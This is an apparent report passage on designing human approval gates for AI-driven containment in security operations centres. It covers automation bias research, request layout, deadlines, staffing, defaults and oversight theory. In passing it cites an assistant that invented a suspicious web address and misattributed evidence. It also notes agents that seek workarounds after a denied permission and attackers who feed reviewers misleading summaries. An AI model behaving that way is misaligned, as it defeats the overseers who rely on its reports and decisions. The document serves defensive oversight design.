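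How the assistant presented evidence affected whether analysts used it. At first it described search results in text, and analysts rarely used it. After it began attaching screenshots of the original pages, its share of the SOC's alerts rose from 1.4% in the first four weeks to 47.9% in the last four. The researchers also made other changes, and the analysts had time to get used to the tool, so screenshots may not explain the whole increase.

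A screenshot makes it easy to confirm that a lookup happened, but the lookup may be irrelevant. In one case, the alert's background notes linked to a known malicious file as an example. The assistant looked up that file and reported it as though it were on the machine under investigation. A screenshot of the result would have been genuine but misleading. In another case, the assistant made up a suspicious web address, and the analyst discovered this only by asking where the address had come from. An approver therefore needs to see what connects each piece of evidence to the machine that would be contained.

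### Whether time pressure makes automation bias worse

Neither study varied how long people had to decide. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) varied this time in *Stuck on Suggestions*, where 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. The experts first worked without AI, then repeated the task at least two weeks later with an AI's estimates on the screen. Half of the images in each round had a ten-second countdown.

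Rosbach and colleagues counted automation bias when an expert's first estimate was on the correct side of a 25% threshold used in genetic testing, but the expert moved to the wrong side after seeing a wrong AI estimate. This happened in 38 of 560 assessments (7%), 19 with a countdown and 19 without. In these cases, the final estimates were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without it. With so few cases and such varied errors, that difference could easily be due to chance. The evidence is stronger that experts gave the AI more weight under time pressure. The average weight rose from 0.48 to 0.54 on a scale from 0 (ignoring the AI's estimate) to 1 (adopting it).

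The 7% can't be used as an approver's error rate, because it is a share of all assessments, including those in which the AI was right. Microsoft's 46% and 54% are shares of only the cases in which the agent was wrong. Some of the pathologists might also have changed their answers on a second viewing without any AI. Overall, the AI made their estimates more accurate, so removing it to prevent automation bias would have made the results worse.

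Other findings on time pressure conflict. *Offloading Score* (2026) cites seven studies as robust evidence that time pressure makes people rely more on tools, while Rosbach and colleagues call the evidence mixed and cite an experiment in which people relied on automation less when time was critical. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compares two other studies that seem to disagree. In one, participants saw an AI prediction at the start, and those with more time were better at moving away from wrong predictions. In the other, participants decided for themselves first, and those with more time were more likely to switch to the AI's recommendation. Both results are consistent with people in a hurry sticking with whichever answer came first. If that is the reason, a hurried approver who sees the software's verdict first will tend to keep it.

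AI advice can improve decisions even under time pressure. Mastrianni and colleagues gave 35 emergency medical providers limited time to decide on treatment for simulated trauma patients. The providers made more correct decisions with AI information and recommendations than without AI, even though some recommendations were wrong, and they took no longer. The recommendation came at the end of each case, after many providers had formed a view.

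Extra effort can also discourage people from correcting a machine. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment with 2,784 participants, who were less likely to correct wrong AI suggestions when doing so took more work or when they viewed AI favourably. The original paper, *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), reports a more mixed result. Participants checked emissions figures that they believed an AI had taken from company reports, and half of them had to enter the right figure whenever they rejected one. This group let more errors through but rejected fewer correct figures, and was slightly more accurate overall (68% against 66%). A bonus for the most accurate participants made no clear difference.

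The kind of error mattered far more. Participants caught 82% of miscopied numbers but only 31% of the errors that required them to understand the reporting rules. A careful reader can catch a containment request that names the wrong server, much like a miscopied number. A request to isolate the right server for a bad reason is harder to catch, because the approver has to know what the server normally does.

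Approvers can also err by rejecting correct advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared military cadets with the general public and found that both groups rejected correct AI advice more often than they followed wrong advice. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found weaker evidence of automation bias among experts doing realistic work than among paid online participants. But in Microsoft's trial, false "harmless" verdicts misled professional analysts even though the task was familiar to them. High stakes may not make people more careful. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), participants with more at stake tended to defer to wrong AI advice more often, although the difference was not significant.

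### A poor request and a good one

Approvers can't judge an action if the request hides what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of AI agents mishandling files and traced 31 of them partly to approval prompts that showed a command without showing its effect. Security requests can have the same fault. Suppose an unfamiliar program has started on a company's order server, and at 14:12 the on-call manager receives this request:

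> Critical threat on ORD-02. AI confidence 94%. Run playbook 7? Approve / Reject

The manager can't tell whether playbook 7 blocks one address or takes the shop offline, or what evidence the 94% is based on. A better request for the same incident would contain the following.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Exact action | Block all outgoing connections from order server ORD-02 until 14:45 |
| Decision state | Suspicious since 14:08 |
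| Evidence for an attack | At 14:05 a program found on no other server started and contacted an address abroad (firewall log attached) |
| Evidence against | The program has its supplier's valid signature; no files have changed |
| Missing | Comparison with the supplier's file list, due at 14:37; a reply from the server's administrator |
| Who is affected | Customers can still order; confirmation emails and stock updates will be late |
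| Cost of waiting | If this is ransomware, it could encrypt the server at any moment and stop all orders |
| How to undo it | The on-call analyst can lift the block in one minute; last rehearsed on 3 November |
| Alternatives | Block only the address abroad; isolate the server, which stops orders; ask the administrator to decide |

The approval request takes about a minute to read. The manager can see that the block is mild, that it lasts only long enough to complete the missing check, and that no attack has been confirmed yet. A manager who knows that the supplier scheduled an update for that afternoon can add this information, which the software lacks.

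The evidence against an attack is the hardest part to prepare. A model that has classified an event as an attack may produce only weak objections to that conclusion, so a separate check should look for harmless explanations, as the second model in AIDA did. The entries should also be short facts with links to the original records. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of tutoring decisions, adding the AI's written reasoning made people more likely to follow wrong suggestions, while highlighting the relevant passages did not. The planted verdicts in Microsoft's trial also show that a wrong answer can easily come with a fluent explanation.

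An attacker may also have written some of the evidence. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* points to research that anticipates attacks meant to show reviewers harmless-looking summaries. The example request therefore cites a firewall log, which an intruder on the order server probably couldn't alter, and leaves out the program's name.

Alternatives are useful because the approver may agree that something is wrong but not with the proposed response. In Amazon's platform for building agents, for example, a person can confirm an action in one mode and change the action's settings or add context in another. In the order server case, the manager could shorten the block or limit it to one address. Rejecting the request should take no more effort than approving it. Beck's results suggest that tired approvers will reject less often if only a rejection requires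 a written reason.

There is little direct evidence on which approval request layout works best in a SOC. Chowdhury and Tanvir note that few studies have tested how different ways of showing a model's confidence affect analysts' decisions to escalate. A SOC should therefore test its requests on its own approvers before relying on them.

### Approving the action that actually runs

The approval must cover the exact action the system carries out. Suppose the request reads "isolate machines showing this pattern", and three machines match when the manager approves it. If 40 match a minute later, the manager has not approved the other 37. The system should store the list of targets, the command, its settings and its duration with the approval, then compare them with the action it is about to run. If anything differs, it should request approval again.

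The same rule applies to anything the command refers to. Approving "playbook 7" is risky if someone can edit the playbook between the approval and the action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* gives the example of a routine-looking command that runs a script, so that approving the command also approves whatever code the script contains. A containment request should therefore identify a fixed version of the playbook. Approval should also lapse if the evidence changes substantially, for instance if the file comparison shows at 14:20 that the program is genuine.

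The scope of a rejection should be equally clear. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of people who use AI assistants to write software, notes that agents look for workarounds after someone denies them permission. A security agent denied permission to isolate a server could get the same result by switching off the server's network port. When an approver rejects an action, the system should also block others that would have the same effect, unless new evidence justifies a new request.

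*From recommendation to remediation in 4 stages*, a guide from Elastic, which sells security and monitoring software, recommends one record that links the evidence, the exact action, the person who decided, the deadline and the result. This is a good standard, but a notification in the guide's own sample code begins "Approved by" and then inserts the reviewer's optional notes instead of a name. A SOC should take the approver's identity from the login system.

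### Deciding first and adding a second approver

A well-prepared request can still lead the approver towards the software's answer. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) recommends that reviewers record their own view before they see the AI's recommendation. For containment decisions, the system could show the evidence and a list of possible actions without marking the one it recommends. It would show its verdict and confidence only after the approver had chosen.

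Microsoft's trial gives a rough idea of the benefits and drawbacks of having analysts decide before they see the verdict, because its control group made every decision unaided. Those analysts took about 2.3 minutes per email, compared with 2.0 for the aware group, a difference that could be chance. They missed far fewer of the attacks that carried a false "harmless" verdict. But they were almost as bad at recognising the false alarms, and they wrongly called 35% of ordinary harmless emails malicious, compared with 14% in the aware group. Deciding first therefore looks most useful for reviewing closures, provided analysts can revise their answer once they see the verdict. It would probably do less to prevent wrongful containment.

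Mastrianni and colleagues report that methods of this kind make people less likely to accept AI recommendations, whether or not the recommendations are right, and that people find such systems less useful. In an experiment they describe, people under time pressure answered faster, with similar accuracy, when they saw the recommendation first. A SOC could reasonably ask approvers to decide before seeing the recommendation in an espionage case that has already lasted four months, but not when ransomware may be minutes from encrypting a server.

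A second approver helps less when both people tend to make the same mistakes. At the error rate in Microsoft's trial, one approver would let through 54% of false alarms, and two approvers whose mistakes were independent would let through about 29%. But some false alarms convince nearly everyone. If half of all false alarms each fooled 90% of approvers and the other half each fooled 18%, one approver would still let through 54% on average, but two would let through 42%.

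The second approver should therefore have different information from the first. A security analyst can assess the program on the order server, while the server's administrator knows whether anyone planned an update. If both get the request at the same time, the delay is only as long as the slower reply, rather than the sum of both.

### Testing approvers with planted mistakes

A SOC can test its approvers by planting bad requests and measuring how many they catch. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a large test of this kind with Claude Code, the company's AI assistant for programmers. The company paid 1,053 testers to do coding work and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Testers rejected only 13.6% of these commands. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

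An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers caught only six commands that it missed, so using both would have raised the total to 89.6%. Anthropic published the result to promote the automated check, and the testers worked in a test environment where they had nothing of their own to lose. A security manager deciding about a live server would probably be more careful. Still, the result suggests that a SOC should run an automated check on each request before a person sees it, since the check adds little delay.

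Anthropic also reports that users approve 97% of individual permission requests but reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes. People may reject a plan just because they want something else, so this doesn't prove that they examine plans more closely. Still, the difference is a reason to try asking approvers to decide on a whole containment plan, with every step listed, instead of on each command separately.

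In a SOC, a planted request might propose isolating a server based on evidence about a different machine. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) suggests a similar test for banks, in which the system intercepts the planted action so that approving it has no effect. The SOC should stop sending tests during a serious incident, because even a two-minute test could delay a real decision.

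The planted mistakes need to vary in difficulty. If every mistake is the name of a server that doesn't exist, approvers will score well but may still miss a plausible but wrong explanation, as Beck's participants often did. The tests also need to include correct requests based on past attacks. Otherwise, an approver who rejected every request would get a perfect score without stopping any intruders.

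A single missed test is weak evidence about an approver's ability. Even after 20 tests with planted mistakes, a measured catch rate of 50% has a margin of error of about 22 percentage points. One two-minute test a week takes less than two hours a year, but at that rate an approver needs nearly five months to complete 20. Ten approvers tested weekly would produce 100 results in ten weeks, enough to estimate the team's catch rate to within about ten points. The SOC can use these team estimates to compare two versions of a request much sooner than it can compare two approvers.

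Tracking how often approvers approve requests takes almost no time, but the rate is hard to interpret. Suppose 90% of requests are correct. An approver who approves 90% of the correct requests and half of the wrong ones approves 86% overall, and so does someone who approves 86% of requests at random. Only planted tests or later investigation of real cases can show which of the two is exercising judgement. A sudden change in the rate is still worth investigating, as is a decision made faster than anyone could read the request.

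Hsu and colleagues would count a system as having human approval only if its logs show that reviewers take time and sometimes edit or reject proposals. If the logs show reflexive acceptance, they would classify the system as one that acts on its own and asks for help only when it needs it. This rule is useful because a SOC can't claim human approval just by turning on the setting. But Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance and people may adapt to whatever the organisation measures. For example, an approver with a target of rejecting 10% of requests can meet it by rejecting some good ones. It is safer to keep individual results out of performance reviews and use missed tests to decide when someone needs a break or more training.

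## Setting deadlines, staffing and the default when nobody answers

Even an approver who catches every planted mistake can't protect a server if the answer arrives after the attack has finished. A SOC needs to know how long its approvals take and decide what the software should do when no answer comes.

### Where the time goes

A human decision has five delays. The times below are illustrative, for a request to isolate a server.

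| Delay | Ends when | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Notification | The approver's phone rings | 2 seconds |
| Acknowledgement | The approver opens the request | 5 minutes |
| Reading | The approver understands the request | 2 minutes |
| Deciding | The approver answers, after phoning the server's administrator | 8 minutes |
| Executing | The server is off the network | 1 minute |

Software handles the first and last steps, and prototypes do both quickly. Vallabhaneni and colleagues measured an average of 2.31 seconds from the first suspicious event to the notification, which is about how long their test took to generate the 25 events that trigger an alert. *SafeGuard* (2026), which describes a security tool for schools and small businesses, reports about 1.5 seconds between an administrator's command and its execution on the target computer, based on a single measurement. Executing the isolation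 that fast would save about one minute out of 16, while getting someone to the request sooner could save several.

Override latency includes the same delays, but it is measured from when the software acts until a qualified person has halted or reversed the action. If acknowledgement alone takes five minutes, a five-minute veto window gives people no real chance to object.

Kang and colleagues turn this into a probability:

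*P*<sub>int</sub> = Pr(a qualified person overrides the action within the time limit)

One paper calculates override latency separately for each level of automation and each time of day, using acknowledgement logs, tests of the override channel and confirmations from on-call staff. In its example audit, human oversight passes if at least 95% of overrides finish within the time limit.

Acknowledgement logs alone make a timely override look more likely than it is, because a person can acknowledge an alert without completing the override. Suppose the channel works 99% of the time, a qualified person then acknowledges within five minutes in 90% of cases, and 90% of those people finish the override before the limit. The probability of a timely override is then 0.99 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 80%.

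Drills measure the whole sequence at once. Suppose a SOC runs 40 unannounced drills with a 15-minute limit, and staff reverse the action in time in 34, finish late in two and never respond in four. The estimated success rate is 85%, with a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. Leaving out the four unanswered drills, as a report of average response times might, would raise the estimate to 94%. The overall rate can also hide a difference between shifts, such as 19 successes in 20 daytime drills and 15 in 20 at night. To show with 95% confidence that at least 95% of night-time overrides finish in time, the SOC would need 59 successful night drills in a row.

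### How a queue slows a ten-minute decision

In the example above, reading and deciding take ten minutes, so one approver can finish six cases an hour. If five requests arrive in an average hour, the approver has some spare time, but requests still pile up because they don't arrive evenly.

The standard model assumes that requests arrive at random and that decision times follow an exponential distribution. If one approver receives λ requests an hour and can decide μ an hour, the average time from request to answer is 1/(μ − λ) hours. The share of requests that take longer than *t* hours is *e*<sup>−(μ − λ)*t*</sup>. The table uses 29 minutes as the limit because that is the average breakout time CrowdStrike reported.

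| Approvers | Requests an hour | Average time to an answer | Share over 29 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 5 | 60 minutes | 62% |
| One | 2 | 15 minutes | 14% |
| Two | 5 | 12 minutes | 9% |

The approver in the first row is idle a sixth of the time, so a manager looking only at workload might see no problem.

For *c* approvers, *SARC* (2026), a framework for controlling AI agents, gives the average wait before anyone starts on a request:

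*W* = *P*(wait) / (*c*μ − λ)

With two approvers and five requests an hour, about a quarter of requests have to wait. The average wait across all requests is about two minutes, and the decision takes another ten.

*SARC* compares this wait with the time in which the proposed action could still be undone easily. For containment, the deadline depends on the attacker instead. The average wait is also too lenient a test. With one approver and two requests an hour, the average is only five minutes, but one request in seven takes more than 29 minutes to answer.

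Requiring approval for fewer actions can speed up the important decisions. Suppose three of the five hourly requests concern laptops and two concern servers. If the head of security pre-authorises the laptop isolations, the average wait for an answer on a server request falls from an hour to 15 minutes without hiring anyone. Putting server requests at the front of the queue helps less. They would wait about 22 minutes on average, and laptop requests would wait 85, by which time an intruder would often have moved to other machines.

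An average across all incidents would hide these delays. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (2026) models cases as either finishing automatically or also waiting for a person. If 90% finish in seconds and the rest take an hour, the average is about six minutes, though no case takes close to six minutes. A SOC should therefore separately report the times for requests that need approval.

Attacks break the model's assumptions because they produce many related requests at once. If 12 requests arrive together and each takes exactly ten minutes, one approver needs two hours to answer them all, and two approvers need one hour. The requests are also likely to be harder than usual, and the approver may be busy running the response. Grouping the 12 requests into one containment plan lets the approver examine their common cause once. A SOC should test its staffing against a burst like this,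 since a monthly average is a poor guide to the worst hour.

### How many people are available

Surveys cover the size of SOCs in more detail than the speed of their approvals. *SANS SOC Survey 2025* (Crowley, 2025) reports that 79% of SOCs operate around the clock and that the most common size is two to ten people. Crowley suggests planning for ten full-time staff. Keeping one seat filled for all 168 hours of the week takes 4.2 people working 40 hours each, before allowing for holidays and sickness. Ten people can therefore fill about two seats, and they also have to investigate alerts and maintain systems. Even a SOC that operates around the clock may have nobody on duty at 3 a.m. who is authorized to take a payment server offline.

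*2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026) surveyed 444 people working in security operations, who most often named a lack of skilled staff as their top challenge. For the tenth year running, the most commonly reported performance measure was the number of incidents handled, used by 70%. Crowley recommends measuring the time from detection to containment instead. The survey doesn't report how long approvals take, so a SOC has to measure that from its own logs and drills.

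The workload figures that vendors circulate need careful reading. SANS Institute's *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (2026) calculates that an organisation with 4,500 alerts a day would need nearly 94 analysts to spend ten minutes on each alert. That is the number of eight-hour shifts needed each day, and covering all seven days with analysts who work 40 hours a week would take about 131 people. The paper's sponsor sells AI for SOCs, and the calculation assumes that every alert needs a person. The paper also cites the 2025 SOC survey for the claim that nearly half of all alerts go uninvestigated, but that figure doesn't appear in Crowley's published report on the survey.

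Most of these alerts never lead to a containment request, but they still affect approvals because the same analyst often works through the alerts and answers the requests.

### Nights, weekends and outside providers

Attackers favour the hours when approvers are hardest to reach. Sophos' *Nowhere, man* (2026), a review of 661 incidents, found that attackers deployed 88% of ransomware outside business hours. Nights and weekends make up about 70% of the week, so attackers were about three times as likely to deploy ransomware in any given hour outside business hours as in one within them. Of 321 attacks with a known start time, 37% began between 11 p.m. and 3 a.m.

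These cases come from organisations that used Sophos' response services, most of which had fewer than 1,000 employees. The median time from intrusion to detection was three days, so many victims had at least one working day to notice the intruder. Better night cover would have helped most where an alert was already waiting for an answer.

A SOC without a night shift needs a named approver on call and a backup. If each has an 80% chance of acknowledging a page within five minutes, independently of the other, paging one after the other gives a 96% chance that at least one acknowledges within ten minutes. Paging both together gives the same chance within five minutes, but wakes two people every time. The chances aren't independent if both phones rely on the same messaging service, because an outage would block both pages.

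Many organisations outsource some of this work. In the 2025 survey, about 41% of respondents whose SOC handled alert triage outsourced at least part of it, and about 37% did so for incident response. According to Crowley's 2026 report, organisations often use outside providers to monitor their systems at night and at weekends. These providers may still have to wake someone at the client for approval before isolating anything.

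Sophos' *MDR threat response* describes three arrangements for its managed detection and response service. In "Notify Only", Sophos reports what it sees but doesn't contain anything. In "Collaborate", it needs the client's written permission to act. In "Authorize", it contains the threat and tells the client afterwards. A client who chooses "Collaborate" can also let Sophos act if none of the client's contacts acknowledges its phone calls.

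This option gives the client a say without leaving an attack unchecked all night, but the fallback depends on whether anyone acknowledges the call. If a contact answers the phone and then spends an hour looking for the right manager, the fallback may never start. The contract should therefore set a deadline for the decision itself.

Sophos recommends naming several contacts in case the first is unavailable. A longer list makes it more likely that somebody answers, but it also delays the default action if nobody does: calling five people in turn for two minutes each takes ten minutes. Everyone on the list should be authorized to decide, since calling a receptionist who isn't takes up time without producing a decision.

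Some clients don't make this choice themselves, because Sophos lets partner companies that manage its service for several customers set those customers' default arrangement, including the option to act when nobody answers. Each client should check what the default allows on its most important systems. An outside analyst may not know that a strange connection is a supplier's nightly transfer, so broad permission to isolate servers is riskier than permission to isolate laptops.

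### Working back from the deadline

The deadline for an approval depends on when the damage might occur. In the earlier ransomware example, encryption starts after 20 minutes and isolation takes one, so the decision has to arrive by minute 19. If the backup approver needs 14 minutes to reach a computer, read the request and decide, the system has to page them by minute five, which gives the first approver five minutes to acknowledge the request.

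Asking for more evidence should not extend the approval deadline. In *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a proposed design for systems of AI agents, the approver can allow, deny or change an action, or ask for more evidence. Each approval request has a deadline, after which the system follows a safe default that the organisation has set. If the deadline is at minute 19, an approver who asks for another log at minute 15 has four minutes for both the search and the decision, and the system should display the time remaining.

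### Choosing the default

The simplest default is to keep waiting. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), a design guide for the software that runs AI agents and controls their tools, found that four of the five products it tested wait indefinitely. It also rules out automatic answers while the software is running. Waiting works when an unanswered request only delays an agent's work. When the request is to contain an attack, waiting has the same effect as a rejection because the attack continues.

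*SARC* requires the system to deny the action if nobody can answer in time, on the grounds that a gate that opens whenever the approvers are busy provides no control when it is most needed. In its example, a purchase order of €50,000 or more lapses after 600 seconds. That is a good rule for purchases, because the company can usually place the order later, but if the system denies a containment action, there may be nothing left to protect by the time someone can approve it.

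The opposite default is to proceed. An approval gate that opens when nobody answers is really a veto window, so someone has to authorise the action in advance. It also takes stronger evidence to justify acting after the wait than before it. Using the earlier symbols, with *C* for the loss from a wrongful containment, *L* for the loss from an uncontained attack and *F* for the share of *L* that became unavoidable during the wait, acting late beats doing nothing when the chance of an attack is above:

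*C* / (*C* + (1 − *F*)*L*)

For the server in the fast attack, where *C* is $400,000, *L* is $500,000 and *F* is 0.5, the threshold rises from 44% to 62% because isolation can now save only half as much, while a mistake still costs the same. The approver's silence doesn't change the chance of an attack, because people sleep through requests whether or not the attack is real.

Escalating to another person keeps the decision with a human, but everyone on the list may fail to answer, so escalation needs one of the other defaults as a fallback. A holding action that expires unless someone renews it can protect the asset while the calls continue.

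The best default depends on the evidence and on how much disruption the action would cause. If a case is found to be benign before the deadline, the system should cancel the approval request. For cases in other states, these defaults are a reasonable starting point.

| Decision state | Cheap action, such as isolating a laptop | Costly action, such as isolating a payment server |
|---|---|---|
| Suspicious | Isolate it as a holding action and page the backup approver | Start a narrower holding action, such as blocking outgoing connections, and page the backup; don't isolate the server |
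| Confirmed | Proceed | Start the narrower holding action and page the backup and the service's owner; isolate the server only if the owner authorised this in advance |
| Unresolved | Isolate it as a holding action until a named person can take the case | Start a narrower holding action if one exists, and keep escalating until a named person accepts the case |

Every automatic step in the table needs advance permission. Where containment could injure someone, as in a hospital or a chemical plant, the default should be to phone the people running the equipment.

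The log should record a timeout as "no answer", not "rejected", so that later readers don't think somebody considered the evidence. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* describes a similar distinction. When a user stops the agent, the system withdraws its open requests, notifies the model that nobody refused them, and won't accept late answers. A SOC's system should also refuse late answers, because a manager who wakes at 7 a.m. and approves a request from 3 a.m. might isolate a server that an analyst cleared at 4 a.m. The system should instead send the request again with current evidence.

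### Who owns an unresolved case

In the earlier payroll example, the case became unresolved at 22:25, and the administrator called back 15 minutes later. Suppose nobody had called.

The software would make the payroll folder read-only, as the head of security had authorised in advance. Nobody edits payroll files overnight, so the restriction could last until 07:30, when staff arrive. An order server would need a much shorter time limit. The expiry time should depend on when a qualified person can take over and how much disruption the restriction causes until then.

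The analyst remains responsible for the case until the head of security accepts it by name. Sending an email or ending a shift doesn't transfer responsibility. Nobody at the HSE had owned the first warning in this way. If the head of security doesn't answer, the system pages the next person on a list that ends with an executive who can accept the risk for the whole organisation. It pages the owner again at 07:00 so the restriction doesn't lapse while everyone assumes somebody else is dealing with it.

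In the morning, the new owner can look for evidence that wasn't available overnight. Comparing the payroll files with the previous day's backup might show whether something had encrypted them. If that doesn't settle the question, the owner can treat the server as compromised and move payroll to a clean replacement, keeping the old disk for investigators. For a laptop, spending a few hours reinstalling it may be less work than investigating further.

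The owner can also lift the restriction and accept the risk, after asking the payroll manager how another incident would affect the next pay run. The record should give the owner's name, the missing evidence, the reason for accepting the risk and a review date.

### Two approvers and compromised channels

Some actions are dangerous enough to need two approvers even at night. On 11 March 2026, attackers wiped devices at Stryker, a medical technology company. SANS Institute (2026) says they reportedly did this through Intune, Microsoft's service for managing computers and phones. CISA (2026) urged other organisations to secure such systems. According to Alston Privacy, CISA's recommendations include requiring a second administrator's approval for wiping devices, installing applications, running scripts and changing administrators' permissions.

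An intruder who controls the containment software could isolate every machine in the company. If mass isolation requires a second approver, one stolen account isn't enough to trigger it. Changes to the approval rules should also require a second approver, because an intruder could otherwise remove the requirement first.

Two-person approval is less likely to produce an answer in time. If each of two approvers has a 90% chance of answering in time, both will do so 81% of the time. With three people on call and any two sufficient, the figure rises to 97%. But keeping two approvers on duty around the clock takes more than eight people, nearly all of the ten-person SOC that Crowley describes. Two-person approval therefore suits wiping devices or isolating a whole site, but it would be wasteful for isolating a single laptop.

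A second approver doesn't help if the intruder controls the system that carries both answers. An intruder inside the company's chat service could read the requests, approve a harmful action, reject a useful one or stop messages from arriving. The SOC needs another way to reach approvers that doesn't depend on the company's logins, such as mobile phones and a printed list of numbers. The analyst should call the approver on the listed number and ignore any new number in a message. Nobody should be able to approve a request about their own account or device, because the intruder may be answering.

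Regular test messages can show that a channel has stopped working, but not whether anyone is reading it. If a test fails during an incident, the SOC should switch to the other route immediately and ignore any approval it can't confirm there.

An attacker who can block messages can choose when the default applies. If the default is to do nothing, blocking the approval request lets the intrusion continue. If the default is to isolate the server, the attacker can take it offline by triggering a false alarm and blocking the message. A limited holding action helps the attacker less in either case, provided that the software can start it without using the compromised channel.

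## Checking the gate against law and research on human oversight

For decades, researchers and lawmakers have studied how people supervise machines' decisions in power plants, courts and welfare offices. A single containment decision can show how much of their work applies to a SOC.

In this invented case, a water company pays a contract engineer by the shift to adjust its pumps from home. At 02:40 on a stormy Sunday, someone uses her login from an unfamiliar device abroad. The security software flags her account for suspension, pending approval from the SOC's on-call analyst. An intruder could change the pump settings within minutes. But if the engineer is travelling with a new laptop, suspending her account leaves nobody to adjust the pumps while a reservoir fills.

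### How much of the decision to automate

*A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) splits a task into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A designer can automate each function to a different degree. For the choice of action, the paper uses a ten-level scale, which looks like this in the engineer's case.

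| Level | What the software does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing; the analyst decides without help |
| 2 to 4 | Suggests every possible response, then a few, then only one |
| 5 | Suspends the account if the analyst approves |
| 6 | Suspends the account after a fixed time unless the analyst objects |
| 7 | Suspends the account, then informs the analyst |
| 8 and 9 | Suspends the account, and informs the analyst only on request or only if its own rules call for it |
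| 10 | Decides and acts without involving anyone |

An approval gate is level 5, a veto window is level 6, and review afterwards is level 7. Advance permission has no level of its own because it is a person's earlier decision about which level applies to which cases.

Separating the four functions helps at 02:40 because the software can look up the engineer's shift, her recent travel and the reservoir's level without asking anyone, and still leave the suspension to the analyst. The analyst can then spend the available minutes on the decision instead of searches.

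Parasuraman and his colleagues generally favour high automation of decisions only where the risk is low. They make an exception when people can't respond in time, as when a nuclear reactor lowers its control rods automatically. Shutting down usually makes a reactor safer, but the water company has no equally safe choice, since either leaving the account open or suspending it could cause a flood.

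The scale also leaves out how long the person has and what they know. Level 5 includes both a gate that gives the analyst 20 seconds and a confidence score and one that gives 20 minutes and the engineer's phone number.

### The hardest cases with the least practice

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automating a task can make the human part harder. Designers automate what they understand and leave the rest to people. Those people get less practice, but the cases they still handle demand more skill.

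Suppose the water company's five analysts used to judge 100 suspicious sign-ins a month, or 20 each. If the software now settles 95 of them, each analyst judges one a month, which the software couldn't settle. The company may also overestimate its analysts if it relies on error rates from when they handled every case, because the easy cases lowered those rates.

Bainbridge's article concerns industrial plants, where serious faults are rare and operators can't cause one for practice. A SOC can replay past intrusions repeatedly, and it can leave some routine sign-ins to analysts when a short delay would do little harm. But Bainbridge pointed out that nobody can simulate a fault they haven't thought of, which is a bigger problem in security because attackers look for situations that defenders have never practised.

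### When a human reviewer makes bad software acceptable

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) surveyed 41 policy documents, mostly passed or proposed laws. Some restrict fully automated decisions, some protect officials' discretion, and others demand "meaningful" oversight. Green argues that the evidence supports none of these approaches, because people are bad at telling when an algorithm is wrong. Police in London, for example, judged live facial recognition matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges often override the scores that predict whether a defendant will reoffend, but usually in harmful ways, such as detaining people whose scores favored release.

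Green also argues that a human reviewer can make faulty software look safe enough to use. If a third of the suspensions proposed by the water company's software were mistakes, managers might keep using it because an analyst approves each one, even if the analyst can't tell which are wrong. Green recommends improving an algorithm that needs frequent overrides or no longer using it.

Green proposes that government agencies justify an algorithm in writing and show evidence that the planned oversight works, and that the public review and approve the case before anyone uses the algorithm. The water company could adopt the first part by testing its analysts with planted mistakes before relying on their oversight. Full public review would be unwise because publishing the detection rules would help intruders avoid them. An internal auditor and a staff representative could review the details instead.

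Green also sorts decisions by how much they depend on individual circumstances and how trustworthy the algorithm is. Isolating an ordinary laptop depends little on circumstances, so software with a good record could do it alone. Whether to suspend the engineer depends on the storm and the shift rota, so Green's scheme would leave that decision mainly or wholly to a person. But the scheme doesn't account for time, and a decision left wholly to a person at 02:40 may come too late.

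The case against human review is also weaker in a SOC than Green's survey suggests. Analysts in Microsoft's trial caught about half of the agent's planted mistakes, and Green acknowledges one similar result where child-welfare staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors. These results suggest that a reviewer can be useful, but they don't justify keeping software that is wrong a third of the time.

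### Who gets the blame

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes how blame for an automated system's failure often falls on the nearest human operator, who may have had little control over it. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the operator absorbs the blame and protects the system and the organisations behind it.

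Green describes a case that fits this pattern. Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man after a false facial recognition match. The three companies that produced the system blamed its users, and the police chief blamed a sloppy investigation. The chief had also admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The investigators made a serious mistake, but they hadn't chosen to buy the system.

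Suppose the water company's analyst approves the suspension at 02:42 and the reservoir overflows. The approval log contains the analyst's name, but it may not record who chose the software, who designed a request that showed only a confidence score, or who left one person on call during a storm. The company should keep the request exactly as the analyst saw it, along with the names of the people who set the rules and the staffing.

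Making somebody the approver doesn't guarantee that they feel responsible. In *Don't blame me* (2026), a study of people overseeing a drone that crashed, participants with no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash. The result covers only how overseers saw their own part, not whom an employer or a court would blame. It does suggest that an approver who can only click "yes" may not take the extra care that managers expect from a named person.

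### What an overseer needs

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) sets out four conditions a person must meet to reduce a system's risks effectively. The table applies them to the analyst at 02:40.

| Condition | Meaning | How the analyst could meet it | How the analyst could fail it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal power | The person can change the outcome | A rejection keeps the account open | Another tool suspends the account anyway |
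| Epistemic access | The person knows enough about the situation and the effects of each choice | The request shows the sign-in, the shift rota and the reservoir level | The request shows only a score |
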